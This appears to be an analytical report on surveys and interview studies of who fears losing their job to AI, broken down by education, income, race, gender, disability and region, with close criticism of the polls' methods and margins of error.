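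Two polls don't fit the explanation that the education gap depends on whose jobs a question covers. Gallup asks workers about their own job and finds no clear gap by education, though the explanation predicts one. The Center Square's question seems to have covered other people's jobs too, since the article describes voters aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, as worried about their own jobs "or those of others in the community". That poll still found more fear among the less educated, although the explanation predicts a smaller gap or none when a question is about society.

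Differences in how strongly people worry might explain some of this. The Center Square's figures by education count only people who are very concerned, whereas Anthropic counts anyone above the lowest point on its scale. Graduates could be more likely to feel at least slightly worried, and less-educated people more likely to feel very worried. Neither organisation has published the breakdown needed to test this. It would also not explain the Gallup result, because Gallup's respondents can only say whether they are worried.

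Asking about households would tend to blur differences by pay, because a low-paid worker may live with a well-paid partner. The Ipsos results might have a similar problem. Ipsos weighted its sample by household income, and if Groundwork used the same income brackets, a part-time shop assistant married to a lawyer would count as a high earner. Couples often have similar schooling, so household questions should blur differences by education less. That makes it harder to attribute the even spread in the Reuters poll to its wording.

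How many low-paid workers seem afraid clearly depends on how strongly the question is worded. In the HarrisX poll reported by Axios, 49% of lower-wage workers thought they could lose their job to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs. Seven months later, only 10% of those earning under $50,000 told Ipsos that AI would replace them. Fear is unlikely to have fallen that far while other polls showed it rising. "Could" sets a much lower bar than "will", and Ipsos also offered four milder alternatives. HarrisX surveyed no higher-paid workers, so its poll can't show whether low-paid workers are more afraid than others. Merit America, a workforce skills charity, co-sponsored the HarrisX poll, and the results it publicised included strong demand for free training.

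Occupation better explains the rise among graduates, and Anthropic interprets its own result the same way. In a separate study of its users, Anthropic compared people by how much of their occupation's work AI was already being used for. Those in the top quarter mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the bottom quarter. The ratio may not hold for workers in general, because the participants already used AI and answered in their own words, and Anthropic used its Claude model to identify which answers counted as a threat.

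The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found a similar pattern when it asked employed people whether AI was affecting their jobs or career opportunities. Postgraduates were about evenly split, while among people with a high school education or less, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 35 percentage points. Every education group was more likely to see an effect on the job market as a whole than on their own work, and graduates were the most likely to see one. The question covered good effects as well as bad, so it measures awareness of AI's effects rather than fear.

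But Young and Mendez report in *What workers are saying about AI* that 7% of white-collar workers in the Ipsos survey expected replacement, against 6% of all workers. The gap should be much larger if working with language and data were the main source of fear. The white-collar category may be too broad to show much, though, since it includes both data-entry clerks and executives. A clerk on $35,000 has both low pay and work that AI can do, and such people might explain why low earners expected replacement more often. To test that, Ipsos would have to compare low-paid and well-paid people in similar occupations, which would need a larger sample.

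People also disagree about which income group AI threatens more. In November 2023, the Heldrich Center (2024), a research centre at Rutgers University, asked 737 US workers whether higher-income workers were more likely than lower-income ones to lose their jobs to AI. In households with incomes below $50,000, 54% agreed, compared with 33% in households with $100,000 or more. Better-off respondents who disagreed did not necessarily think the poor were in more danger, since they may have thought the risks were equal. But many low-income respondents evidently thought higher earners were more at risk, which may be another reason why half of the low-paid workers in the Ipsos survey expected no effect on their own job.

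Taken together, the American polls provide moderate evidence that low-paid workers are more afraid for their own jobs, and strong evidence that they are less likely to expect to benefit from AI. The polls do not support the idea that less-educated people are generally more afraid. Their results differ partly because of whose jobs they ask about and what kind of work respondents do, but no pollster has tested both explanations in one survey.

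### Education, ideology and fear in Latin America

In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Andrea Cremaschi, Dae-Jin Lee and Manuele Leonelli of IE University in Madrid examined the same question in 16 Latin American countries. They analysed answers from 48,403 people in four rounds of Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. The wording of the survey question changed in each round.

| Year | Statement about AI or robots | Agreed or strongly agreed |
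|---|---|---|
| 2017 | They will destroy more jobs than they create | About 76% |
| 2018 | They will take the respondent's job or a family member's | 84% |
| 2020 | They will take away the respondent's workplace within 10 years | About 45% |
| 2023 | They will take the respondent's job within 10 years | About 47% |

The researchers treat these statements as equivalent in their models and report that fear peaked in 2018. They acknowledge that including family members probably raised agreement that year, and suggest that media attention may have contributed. Nobody strongly disagreed in 2018, although more than 12% did in both 2020 and 2023. A change in opinion is unlikely to have eliminated an answer across 16 countries, so Latinobarómetro may have offered or recorded the choices differently that year. The peak is therefore poor evidence that people were more afraid in 2018. Only the last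 two rounds are similar enough to compare, and fear hardly changed between them.

To find out who was more afraid, the researchers used ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic moves people along a scale of answers when the others stay the same. Their model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y \le k)}{P(Y > k)} = \theta_k - x\beta$$

where *Y* is a person's answer, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, *k* is a point on that scale, *θ* marks the boundary between one answer and the next, *x* stands for the person's characteristics and *β* for the strength of each one's effect. They fitted it separately for each country and year, adding a characteristic only if it improved predictions for people left out of the fitting. Education was the most consistent predictor, followed by political ideology. The researchers conclude that less-educated people were more afraid, and that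 people in the political centre were slightly less afraid than those on the left or right. People on the left were more worried in 2017 and 2018, but by 2023 that pattern had weakened and in some countries reversed.

The direction of these results is less certain than the paper suggests. In the equation, a positive *β* makes strong agreement more likely, so it should mean more fear. The researchers read it that way for age, concluding from mostly negative values that younger people were more afraid, but for education and ideology they read negative values as more fear. If all the models used the same scale, the two readings cannot both be right. If the age reading is correct, less-educated Latin Americans were less afraid rather than more.

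The link with education was weak, whatever its direction. The researchers also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact about a person helps predict another. In 2023, knowing someone's education removed only about 0.2% of the uncertainty about their answer, compared with about 2% for their country. The figure for education is larger when all four years are pooled than in any single year, which can happen only if the recorded mix of education levels changed between rounds. Part of the pooled link must therefore reflect the changes in the question.

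The researchers then sorted people into four clusters by background, economic outlook and trust in institutions, without using their answers about robots. "Optimistic Institutionalists" trusted government and expected the economy to improve. "Disillusioned Pessimists" had little trust in anyone, thought the economy was bad and getting worse, and were more likely to live in small or mid-sized towns. "Moderate Progressives" were younger and better educated than average. "Distrustful Urbanites" were well-educated residents of large cities who had little trust in government or the courts.

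In 2020, 48% of the pessimists agreed that robots would take their workplace, against 42% of the optimists. By 2023 agreement ranged only from 45% among the optimists to 49% among the Moderate Progressives, with the pessimists at 48%, although the paper describes the pessimists as consistently the most afraid. That year the pessimists had the largest shares of both strong agreement (17%) and strong disagreement (15%). People who are distrustful and gloomy about the economy seem slightly more afraid, but the difference is far too small to divide the population into frightened and unfrightened groups. The models include neither income nor occupation, so they cannot show whether the low-paid were more afraid than others with the same education.

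## How does the fear differ by race, gender and disability?

Black workers in the United States seem more likely than white workers to expect AI to replace their jobs, although Black Americans also tend to view AI more favourably. Women are less hopeful than men about what AI will do to jobs, but there is little evidence that they are more afraid of losing their own. Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people have more negative attitudes to AI in general, but researchers have hardly asked them about losing work to it.

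### Black and white workers

In the Ipsos survey of June 2026, 12% of Black workers said AI would replace their job, compared with 4% of white workers. Groundwork Collaborative calls Black workers "far more likely" to expect this. This threefold difference is larger than the difference by income, with workers earning under $50,000 twice as likely as high earners to say AI would replace their job.

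Neither organisation has published the number of Black workers who answered, so any margin of error depends on an assumption. Ipsos put the question to 1,309 employed people. If they resembled the US workforce, about 150 were Black and about 800 were white. The margin of error on the difference is then

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.16 \times \left(\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{150} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{800}\right)} = 0.058$$

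or 5.8 percentage points, where 1.16 is the design effect for the whole sample. The true gap probably lies between 2 and 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. With only 100 Black workers, the margin would be 7.0 points and the 8-point gap would just survive. With 75, the margin would be 8.1 points and the gap could be chance, but Ipsos would have had to reach half as many Black workers as expected.

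The result still depends on only 18 workers (12% of 150). If six of them had chosen another answer, the share would have been 8%, and the remaining 4-point gap would have been within its margin of error. Groundwork also compared workers by pay, education and type of job. When an organisation publishes the most striking of many comparisons, chance has often exaggerated some of them. The survey is fair evidence that Black workers are more likely to expect replacement, but poor evidence that they are three times as likely.

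Black and white workers differed only on how AI would affect their own jobs. Ipsos found no racial divide on whether AI would make work in the US economy better or worse.

Black Americans also report more upheaval in their careers than respondents as a whole, according to *AI for Economic Opportunity* (2025) by Jobs for the Future (JFF), a US nonprofit that works on training and employment. JFF surveyed 2,754 people aged 16 and over in November 2024. It oversampled several groups, and 529 of its respondents were Black.

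| Answer | Black respondents | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools daily or weekly | 53% | 39% |
| Use AI to do their work (workers only) | 47% | 35% |
| Feel prepared to use AI in their job (workers only) | 64% | 44% |
| Think AI does more good than harm in society | 54% | 45% |
| Need new skills because of AI | 71% | 53% |
| Have changed career plans because of AI, or are considering it | 45% | 31% |

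The last row includes people who might change career "someday". Excluding them, 32% of Black respondents and 19% of all respondents had changed their plans or expected to soon. JFF found a similar difference a year later, when 38% of people of colour and 23% of all respondents were changing career because of AI or planning to soon.

A change of career may reflect fear, opportunity or both. In 2024, 36% of Black respondents had used AI to get a better job, almost twice the share in the whole sample, though 15% said it had made little difference. JFF asked about job fear most directly when it asked workers how AI tools were affecting their experience of work, and 14% of Black workers said the tools created concerns about job security. JFF did not publish the figure for other workers, so it is unclear whether Black workers were more concerned.

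### Attitudes to AI in general

Oliver Haimson of the University of Michigan, who studies how marginalised people use technology, led the fullest comparison of disadvantaged groups. According to The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI?*, participants in his team's study of transgender people's views on augmented reality kept bringing up their distrust of AI unprompted. The team then set out to learn how common this distrust was.

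Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, describes a survey he and three colleagues conducted of 742 people in the United States. They combined a nationally representative sample with an oversample of transgender, nonbinary and disabled people and racial minorities. They asked participants whether they viewed AI positively, whether they thought it would improve their life or work, and whether they planned to use it.

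These questions measure attitudes to AI in general, and none is about losing a job. A graphic designer who uses AI every day could therefore score quite high even if she expects it to put her out of work, while someone who refuses to use it on principle would score low even in a job that no machine can do.

The researchers scored attitudes from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more favourable views. Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), an article on a Michigan news site, gives the averages for nonbinary people, transgender people, women and men. The other averages come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the study.

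| Group | Average | Compared with | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | 3.84 | Everyone else | 5.12 | −1.28 |
| Transgender people | 4.12 | Cisgender people | 5.12 | −1.00 |
| Disabled people | 4.68 | Nondisabled people | 5.14 | −0.46 |
| Women | 4.96 | Men | 5.32 | −0.36 |
| People of colour | 5.15 | White people | 4.74 | +0.41 |
| Black people | 5.26 | White people | 4.74 | +0.52 |

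The consultancy's summary needs some caution because it is inconsistent. It puts nonbinary people only 0.52 points below cisgender men (men whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at their birth), but its own averages imply a gap of nearly 1.5 points. Those averages match Thumbwind's where both give them.

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so only nonbinary people had an unfavourable view on average. Transgender people were close to neutral. Women and disabled people were mildly favourable, but less so than men and nondisabled people. The title of the University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) is therefore misleading. Among disabled people, those who were neurodivergent (autistic, for example) or had a mental health condition were particularly negative.

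Haimson suggests that people are reacting to harm that AI has already done. Facial recognition systems often misclassify transgender and nonbinary people, and diagnostic systems can keep disabled people from getting the care they need. The survey shows that these groups feel differently about AI, but not that experiences like these are the reason. Poverty does not seem to be the main reason, since Thumbwind reports that the differences remained after adjusting for income, education and exposure to technology.

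Black participants, however, were half a point more positive than white ones. The researchers had expected people of colour to be more negative, because many studies have documented racial bias in AI. The oversampling of transgender and nonbinary people may have enlarged this gap. If the extra participants were mostly white, they would have lowered the white average, unless the researchers adjusted for the oversampling.

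A much larger study, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), also found more trust in AI among people of colour. The researchers asked almost 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with a metaphor and to answer three questions about trust. They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research. The participants closely matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers sorted the metaphors into 20 common types, such as a tool, a friend or a thief, and used language models to score how warm, competent and human each one made AI seem.

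People of colour trusted AI more than white people did, and women trusted it less than men did. The racial difference may arise because people of colour were more likely to use humanlike metaphors for AI, and people who used such metaphors tended to trust it more. But women were also more likely to see AI as humanlike and still trusted it less. The metaphors and their scores together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in trust. The study treats people of colour as one group here. It supports Haimson's finding on attitudes but is not evidence about job fear, because people can trust what AI produces and still fear for their jobs.

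Black Americans don't view every use of AI more favourably than white Americans do. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites an earlier study by Beets and colleagues, in which Black respondents tended to be more concerned than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks.

### Why expect replacement and still like AI?

The two results are easier to reconcile when put on the same scale. About 88% of Black workers did not tell Ipsos that AI would replace them, so the average attitude can be favourable even if a minority is frightened. If people who expect replacement scored two points lower on Haimson's scale than everyone else, the 8-percentage-point difference in expected replacement would lower the Black average by only 0.16 points relative to the white one (0.08 × 2), less than a third of the 0.52-point gap in the opposite direction.

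The same person can also want to use AI and be anxious about it. For *Beyond the blank slate*, Guillemet and Korpan (2025) surveyed 58 Black women in the United States. They found that 73% wanted to use AI in their jobs and 53% were anxious about its future use. These shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% must have felt both. The researchers found participants through community and personal networks, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Black women think nationally. The anxiety may also have been more about policing than employment, because 67% thought organisations used AI to spy on people and only 15% supported its use by law enforcement.

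The dates could also matter. Black respondents took JFF's survey in November 2024, and the Haimson study appeared in June 2025, a year before Ipsos asked about replacement. In the year after JFF's 2024 survey, the share of all respondents who thought AI did more good than harm in society fell from 45% to 38%, while the share who thought the reverse rose from 41% to 44%. Black Americans may also have become less favourable towards AI. No survey has put both questions to the same people at the same time.

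The available figures give little evidence that occupation explains why Black workers expect replacement more often than white workers. NextShark's *Asian Americans more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, survey finds* cites a Pew study in which 15% of Black workers held jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 20% of white workers. Young and Mendez allow a rougher check. They found that 7% of white-collar workers expected replacement, so even if every Black worker had a white-collar job, occupation would predict a figure of about 7%, well short of the 12% of Black workers who expect it. Narrower occupations could still matter, since customer-service agents and payroll clerks may feel far more threatened than other office workers, but Ipsos has not published results at that level.

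Pay can't explain much of the racial gap either. Groundwork found a 5-point difference between workers earning under $50,000 and high earners. If half of Black workers and a third of white workers earned under $50,000, and everyone else answered as high earners did, that difference would produce a racial gap of less than one point.

Black workers may be more likely to have an employer that uses AI. In JFF's 2024 survey, 28% of Black respondents had access to paid AI tools through an employer or school, compared with 16% of all respondents. Such access could make people both more favourable towards AI and more afraid of it, because they use the tools and see what they can do. Gallup found more fear of job loss where employers had adopted AI, but the difference was only 8 or 9 points. If adoption were 12 points more common among Black workers' employers, that would add about one point to the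 racial gap in fear.

Age might add a little more to the gap between Black and white workers. Black Americans are younger on average than white Americans, and in Gallup's August poll workers under 45 were roughly 15 percentage points more likely than older workers to fear that technology would make their job obsolete. If the share of workers under 45 were 10 points higher among Black workers than among white workers, this would add about 1.5 points to the gap.

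Pay, age and employers' adoption of AI might together account for about 3 points of the racial gap. That would explain the whole gap if its true size were 2 or 3 points, near the bottom of its range, but not if it were 8. These are rough calculations from separate polls, and some of the three factors overlap.

General job insecurity is perhaps the most plausible remaining explanation. Black workers in the United States have long had a higher unemployment rate than white workers, and people who expect to be among the first to go in any round of layoffs may expect the same from AI. Ipsos has yet to report the answers to its layoff question, which could test this if they were broken down by race.

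Black Americans' more favourable attitudes need different explanations. One with some support is that they see AI as more useful. Among people in JFF's survey who wanted to become more familiar with AI, 52% of Black respondents gave personal benefit as a reason, compared with 47% overall. Black Americans' more frequent use of AI and the better jobs they have found with it are also consistent with this explanation. In workshops on healthcare, Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, of Google Research, found "cautious optimism" among 18 Black adults, who saw AI as a possible way round barriers to good care, for example by giving them a second opinion. People may have more to gain from AI when existing institutions serve them badly.

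Haimson has suggested something similar, a "pragmatic or hopeful openness" to technology even in the face of harm. Thumbwind connects this with "Black optimism", the idea that marginalised communities may see technology as empowering despite the barriers they face. Haimson's data can't test this, and he proposes interviews to explore it.

Youth is a weaker explanation for the attitudes. In JFF's survey, younger Black respondents were more familiar with AI than older ones. But Cheng and colleagues found that older Americans trusted AI more, so in that study the relative youth of people of colour should have lowered their trust in AI.

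Researchers have tested few of these explanations. Thumbwind's account implies that income, education and exposure to technology don't explain the difference in attitudes. Nobody has published a comparable test of workers' expectations of being replaced by AI. Such a test would require asking several hundred Black workers and several hundred white workers of similar age, pay and occupation whether they expect to be replaced and how they view AI in general.

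### Women

JFF repeated its survey in November 2025 with more than 3,000 Americans. The research firm AudienceNet conducted it, according to Reese's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026). The survey oversampled women, people of colour, people without a four-year degree and people with a record of arrest, conviction or imprisonment. JFF's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) reports that 49% of women thought AI was doing more harm than good and 33% thought the opposite.

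JFF did not publish men's answers to that question, but they can be estimated from the overall results, in which 44% of respondents saw more harm and 38% saw more good. If men and women had equal weight, about 39% of men saw more harm and 43% more good. That would make men slightly positive on balance, while women were clearly negative.

The gap was wider on jobs, where 31% of women were somewhat or very optimistic about AI's impact, compared with 47% of men. With about 1,500 people of each sex, a 16-point difference is far too large to be chance. Women were also less optimistic about AI in education (36% against 52%) and less interested in using AI more or learning more about it (31% against 44%).

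These answers reflect fear for society more than personal fear. The question about harm covered society as a whole and combined employment, wealth and quality of life, so a woman worried mainly about the cost of living could give the same answer as one worried about layoffs. JFF also asked about specific harms, and 45% of all respondents were concerned about job displacement or changes to wages and work, but JFF has not published that result by sex.

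Reuters found no such divide in personal fear, with men and women about equally likely to worry about someone in their household losing work. But a question about the household would make any difference harder to detect, because many women live with a man and both would be answering about the same two jobs. Groundwork's brief gives no figures by sex for expected replacement. Women may be more afraid for their own jobs, but the surveys that found them more pessimistic about AI did not include a question about this.

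Women's lower optimism may partly reflect a more cautious view of AI in general. They scored lower than men in Haimson's study and trusted AI less in the metaphor study. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also cites Borwein and colleagues, who found in 2024 that men and women differed in their attitudes to automation and AI at work.

Results from Britain are similar. Women there are more likely than men to view AI as a risk and to want a cautious approach to adopting it, according to *What the UK thinks about AI*, a study by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. Among UK students, 52% of young men and 38% of young women thought AI was positive for the country, according to Euronews (2026). Of the same students, 68% were concerned about job losses related to AI. Euronews does not divide that figure by sex, so the British evidence, like the American, does not show whether women and men differ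 in their worry about losing work to AI.

Attitudes can also differ by gender within a racial group. In JFF's 2024 survey, among Black respondents who were in education or seeking it, 64% of men were optimistic about AI's future impact on workers, compared with 35% of women. These figures may be based on few people. If only 45 men and 45 women answered, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points, so the 29-point gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Black women were also less likely than Black men to use AI every week (47% against 58%) and to want to learn more about it (56% against 75%).

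Men therefore account for much of the favourable average among Black Americans. The figure for Black women, 35%, is below the 49% for all learners in the survey. Haimson's racial averages do not show that Black women are enthusiastic about AI.

### Transgender, nonbinary and disabled workers

Haimson's study found that transgender and nonbinary people are more negative about AI. So did a study by Ungless and colleagues, according to *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a paper on how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for personal advice. But there seems to be no published figure for how many transgender or nonbinary workers fear losing their job to AI.

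Their general attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for data on their fear of losing work, because the reasons Haimson gives for those attitudes, such as facial recognition that misclassifies people, have little to do with employment. Attitudes and use may also reinforce each other. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, notes that the artists' refusal to use generative AI may have shaped their views of it. If that holds more widely, transgender and nonbinary people's low scores on Haimson's scale could partly reflect less experience of using AI. The scale can't separate attitudes from use, because it counts an intention to use AI as part of a favourable attitude.

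Researchers know more about how disabled people work with AI than about their fear of being displaced by it. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in the United States between July and October 2025, of 1,374 people who had worked for pay, 57% of them disabled. It covers job applications, AI use at work, employers' rules and monitoring, but includes no result on fear of losing a job to AI.

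In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, disabled and nondisabled workers were equally likely to use AI at work, at 68%. However, the survey recruited only people who already used AI, so it missed those most likely to dislike it. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree. The result therefore does not show that disabled workers in general use AI as much as others, and it does not necessarily contradict the more negative attitudes that Haimson found.

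People may also use a technology they distrust because they need it. For some disabled workers, AI can make a job possible while also threatening it. In the survey, 32% of disabled workers used AI at work to describe images and 25% used it for captions, compared with 13% and 14% of nondisabled workers. One worker who was blind and had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) relied on AI transcripts and summaries of meetings, and said AI had helped them earn a bonus.

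Shock and Silverman also document ways in which disabled people can lose work to automation even when it does not replace what they do. Many employers now screen applicants with automated tests and interviews, which may or may not use AI. Of the disabled candidates who had taken one, 10% ran out of time and 15% had other trouble completing it, compared with 5% of nondisabled candidates for each problem. The numbers are small, with 21 disabled people and three nondisabled people reporting other trouble. One blind candidate for a contract had to take an English test that warned against having other applications open, so the candidate closed the screen reader, which reads out what is on the screen, and hired a friend to click the buttons.

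Monitoring can create a similar problem for people already in work. One disabled worker whose employer had agreed to extra breaks said the monitoring software had "flagged" them "for underperformance". Only 12 disabled workers reported a conflict between monitoring and an adjustment for their disability. Disabled workers were also no more likely than others to say their employer monitored them (16% against 21%).

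Neither problem counts as AI job displacement, because AI isn't doing the person's work. The Ipsos survey therefore has no suitable answer for someone who fears losing a job because software misjudges them. The closest option is that AI will make the job worse. If many disabled workers fear losing jobs this way, a question about replacement alone would understate how threatened by AI they feel.

### Latino, migrant and British minority ethnic workers

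Neither Groundwork's brief nor JFF's report on Black workers gives a figure for Latino workers' fear of losing their jobs, although Ipsos interviewed people in Spanish as well as English and JFF's 2024 survey included 540 Hispanic respondents.

The Ipsos results allow a rough estimate for everyone who is neither Black nor white, a group in which Latinos are the majority. If 60% of workers were white and 12% were Black, the remaining 28% must have answered in a way that brings the national figure to 6%:

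$$\frac{6 - (0.60 \times 4) - (0.12 \times 12)}{0.28} \approx 7.7$$

About 8% of them would then have expected replacement, twice the share of white workers. But Ipsos rounds its figures to whole numbers, so from rounding alone the result could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%, and sampling error widens that range. The estimate also combines Latino workers with Asian Americans, whose position is different. According to NextShark, Asian workers were the most likely to hold highly exposed jobs, at 24%, and were the only racial group in a recent Pew survey that was more optimistic than concerned about AI. Hispanic workers were the least likely to hold such jobs, at 13%.

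There seems to be no figure for migrant workers. Ipsos weighted its Hispanic respondents by whether they mainly spoke English, Spanish or both, but not by country of birth. Language is only a loose guide to who has migrated recently, because many Spanish speakers were born in the United States and many migrants come from non-Spanish-speaking countries.

British researchers have made more effort to include ethnic minorities, though mostly in studies of subjects other than job loss. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents from October and November 2024. The researchers asked about awareness, benefits and concerns for eight uses of AI: facial recognition in policing, assessments for welfare, loans and cancer, chatbots for general use and for mental health, robotic care assistants, and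 driverless cars. Some of these could affect employment, but none is specifically about AI doing the respondent's own job.

The clearest ethnic differences in the institute's summary concern policing. Facial recognition worried 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public. With 198 Black respondents, the margin of error on the first figure is about 7 points before weighting, so the gap between Black people and the public is unlikely to be due to chance. Like the American work on health risks, these results show that a minority can be more worried about one use of AI without being more worried about AI in general, but they don't show whether Black Britons fear for their jobs.

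The Tony Blair Institute found that people from ethnic minorities in Britain were less likely than others to say they weren't interested in generative AI, and more likely to say they couldn't afford it. The first finding resembles the enthusiasm of Black respondents in JFF's survey. *UK Compass*, which combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults and an additional sample of ethnic minority voters, describes public views of AI as "broadly consistent across demographics". Neither result measures personal fear, and there seems to be no published estimate of it for British minority ethnic workers.

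The Ada Lovelace Institute's experience shows why such an estimate would be hard to produce. Its researchers assessed nine survey providers and chose the one best able to reach minorities. They wanted at least 380 people from each minority ethnic group, and got 433 Asian respondents. But the provider's panel had only 353 Black members in the United Kingdom. The researchers invited all of them, and 198 took part. If 60% of those had a job, about 120 Black workers could have answered a question about losing it to AI, and the result would have had a margin of error of 9 percentage points.

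## What do people in marginalised communities say in interviews?

In interviews and workshops, few people in marginalised communities have said they expect AI to take their own jobs. Queer artists in the United States feared mainly for other artists. Residents of a South African township worried that they couldn't afford AI and that older people would lose standing because of it. Trainee technicians in India were sure that no machine could do their work. Black Americans talked more about gaining from AI than about losing work to it, though researchers have rarely asked them about job loss.

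Each of these studies involved between 10 and 38 people, so they are useful for understanding the reasons people gave but too small to estimate how common those reasons are.

### Who took part

*AI in the Black Community* (2025), a report by the training nonprofit JFF, draws on interviews with 29 Black Americans over three months and presents six of their stories. The six are a teacher, a student, the head of a small creative agency, a young entrepreneur, a mother of eight who wants to become a software developer, and a 63-year-old technology veteran. JFF doesn't explain how it found the 29 people or chose the six, but it was looking in particular for "innovative ways people are using AI" to get ahead. All six already used AI, and three also taught other people about it. Black Americans who avoid AI, or who have lost work to it, might have told very different stories.

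In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) used design fiction, in which participants invent stories about a future technology for researchers to interpret. They circulated a survey through personal contacts, departmental message channels and group chats for Black Americans in Seattle. Of the 172 people who answered, 71 qualified and 10 completed the workshops. All ten were aged 18 to 34 and had used AI tools, and eight had a bachelor's degree. In two online sessions, they took turns writing the beginning, middle or end of ten short stories, seeing only some of what the others had written.

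The 15 artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* answered a call on Reddit and Twitter and spoke to researchers between March and May 2024. Ten were transgender, nonbinary or otherwise gender non-conforming, and four were disabled. None was Black, and nobody who gave an age was over 33. Eight never used generative AI and nine disliked it, though the researchers had invited both supporters and opponents. Only one made a living mainly from art, so the group had little experience of depending financially on the work they feared for.

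For *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (2026), Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues held three one-day workshops in Ocean View, a poor township in Cape Town. The apartheid government created the township in 1968 for people it had forced from their homes. Residents discussed AI and then designed tools they would like to have. A local arts organisation, two of whose leaders co-wrote the paper, invited people it already knew. Attendance fell from 24 in October 2024 to 12 in February 2025, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in AI. Some of the discussion followed a community leader's talk about AI's possible benefits and its effects on employment.

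The Indian interviews took place in 2018 and 2019, well before ChatGPT. For *Towards an AI-powered Future that Works for Vocational Workers*, Thakkar, Kumar and Sambasivan (2020) interviewed 38 students in Bangalore who were learning trades such as welding and electrical work or taking computing courses. Thakkar visited three training institutes repeatedly, and students referred him to others. All the students came from poor families, and all but three were the first in their family to go to college. Only six were women. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, and the team acknowledges that students may have censored themselves.

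The table shows which reasons appear in the published accounts. Some people in a group marked "no" may still have held the view, because the researchers asked different questions and published only part of what people told them.

| Reason | Bangalore students | Ocean View residents | Queer artists | Black Americans (JFF) | Black Americans (Basoah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past exclusion from good jobs | Yes | Yes | No | Partly (hiring software) | No |
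| Doubt that retraining will reach them | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Loss of craft or identity | Partly (work as identity) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly (everyday skills) |
| Distrust of employers | Partly | No | Yes | Partly (hiring only) | No |
| Belief that manual or physical work is safe | Yes | Dancers only | No | No | No |
| Hope for a way round gatekeepers | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

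### Why some people feel safe

Thakkar and colleagues first asked the students what they thought of automation, then gave them examples of its good and bad outcomes in industries such as banking and telecommunications. All 38 remained confident that their own jobs were safe. An 18-year-old welder asked how a machine could do work that people have to do with their hands. Others thought machines could only repeat a task, so a technician would always have to step in when something went wrong.

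The 12 students on computing courses were confident too, so manual work can't be the whole explanation. Thakkar and his co-authors trace the confidence partly to caste, the inherited social ranking that still affects what work many Indians can get. Most of the students came from lower castes, and a technical trade offered them a better position than their parents had as labourers, farmers or domestic workers. They also ranked machines below people, which made it hard to imagine a machine taking a skilled person's place. The choice of examples probably helped as well, since a student could accept that banks had automated jobs and still think that welding was different.

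In Ocean View, performers disagreed about the threat from AI depending on what they performed. A 28-year-old woman said AI was not much of a threat to dance because new moves came out every day, but that it could already sing and write lyrics. A 19-year-old in music said his industry was "panicking" because AI could mimic artists' voices. Both were in the same discussion group and lived in the same township, so their views more likely differed because of their work than because of their community.

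Neither the queer artists nor the Black Americans said that physical work was safe from AI. Few of them seem to have done such work for a living, so this is weak evidence that they would disagree with the welder.

### What employers will settle for

Several queer artists also doubted that AI could do creative work properly, but this didn't reassure them. One cartoonist said artists were already out of work because employers "falsely believe" that AI can replace them. Unlike the Bangalore students, who had considered AI's abilities, he was considering what employers would accept. An illustrator who is right that AI draws worse than she does may still lose a commission to it if the client only wants something cheap.

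Another artist expected managers to cut a one-week deadline to two days once their staff had AI, making the job worse but not eliminating it. The only participant who earned a living mainly from art, a game designer, thought AI appealed less to developers than to executives who wanted to employ fewer of them.

Most of the others worried about people whose income depended on art, which is a clear case of sociotropic concern. A poll about only their own jobs would probably have recorded many of them as unafraid. Some blamed the economic system more than the technology, and one said nobody would be discussing the fear of replacement if artists didn't need to support themselves with their art. The researchers interpreted the interviews through a strand of queer theory that stresses community and opposition to capitalism, so another team might have given these views less prominence.

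The Bangalore students had more trust in employers. They expected to work extra hours when the boss needed it and, in return, to get time off or a wage advance when a relative died or married. But when Thakkar and his co-authors asked them to plan for a workplace with more automation, they wanted protection that didn't depend on the boss's goodwill. They suggested unions, longer notice periods, a legal ratio of machines to people, and a right to take complaints to senior managers. They also thought displaced workers should stay on to operate the machines. Because they were all still students, their trust may have come more from expectation than from experience.

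Among the Black Americans, only Angel H., the aspiring developer interviewed by JFF, expressed distrust, and it was about hiring. Angel said software that screens CVs "puts people like me at a disadvantage" because it can overlook applicants without the skills it looks for. The published account of the Ocean View workshops contains no complaints about employers using AI, although many residents have insecure, very low-paid jobs. The workshops focused on what AI might do for the community, which gave people little reason to bring up their employers.

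### Craft, identity and standing

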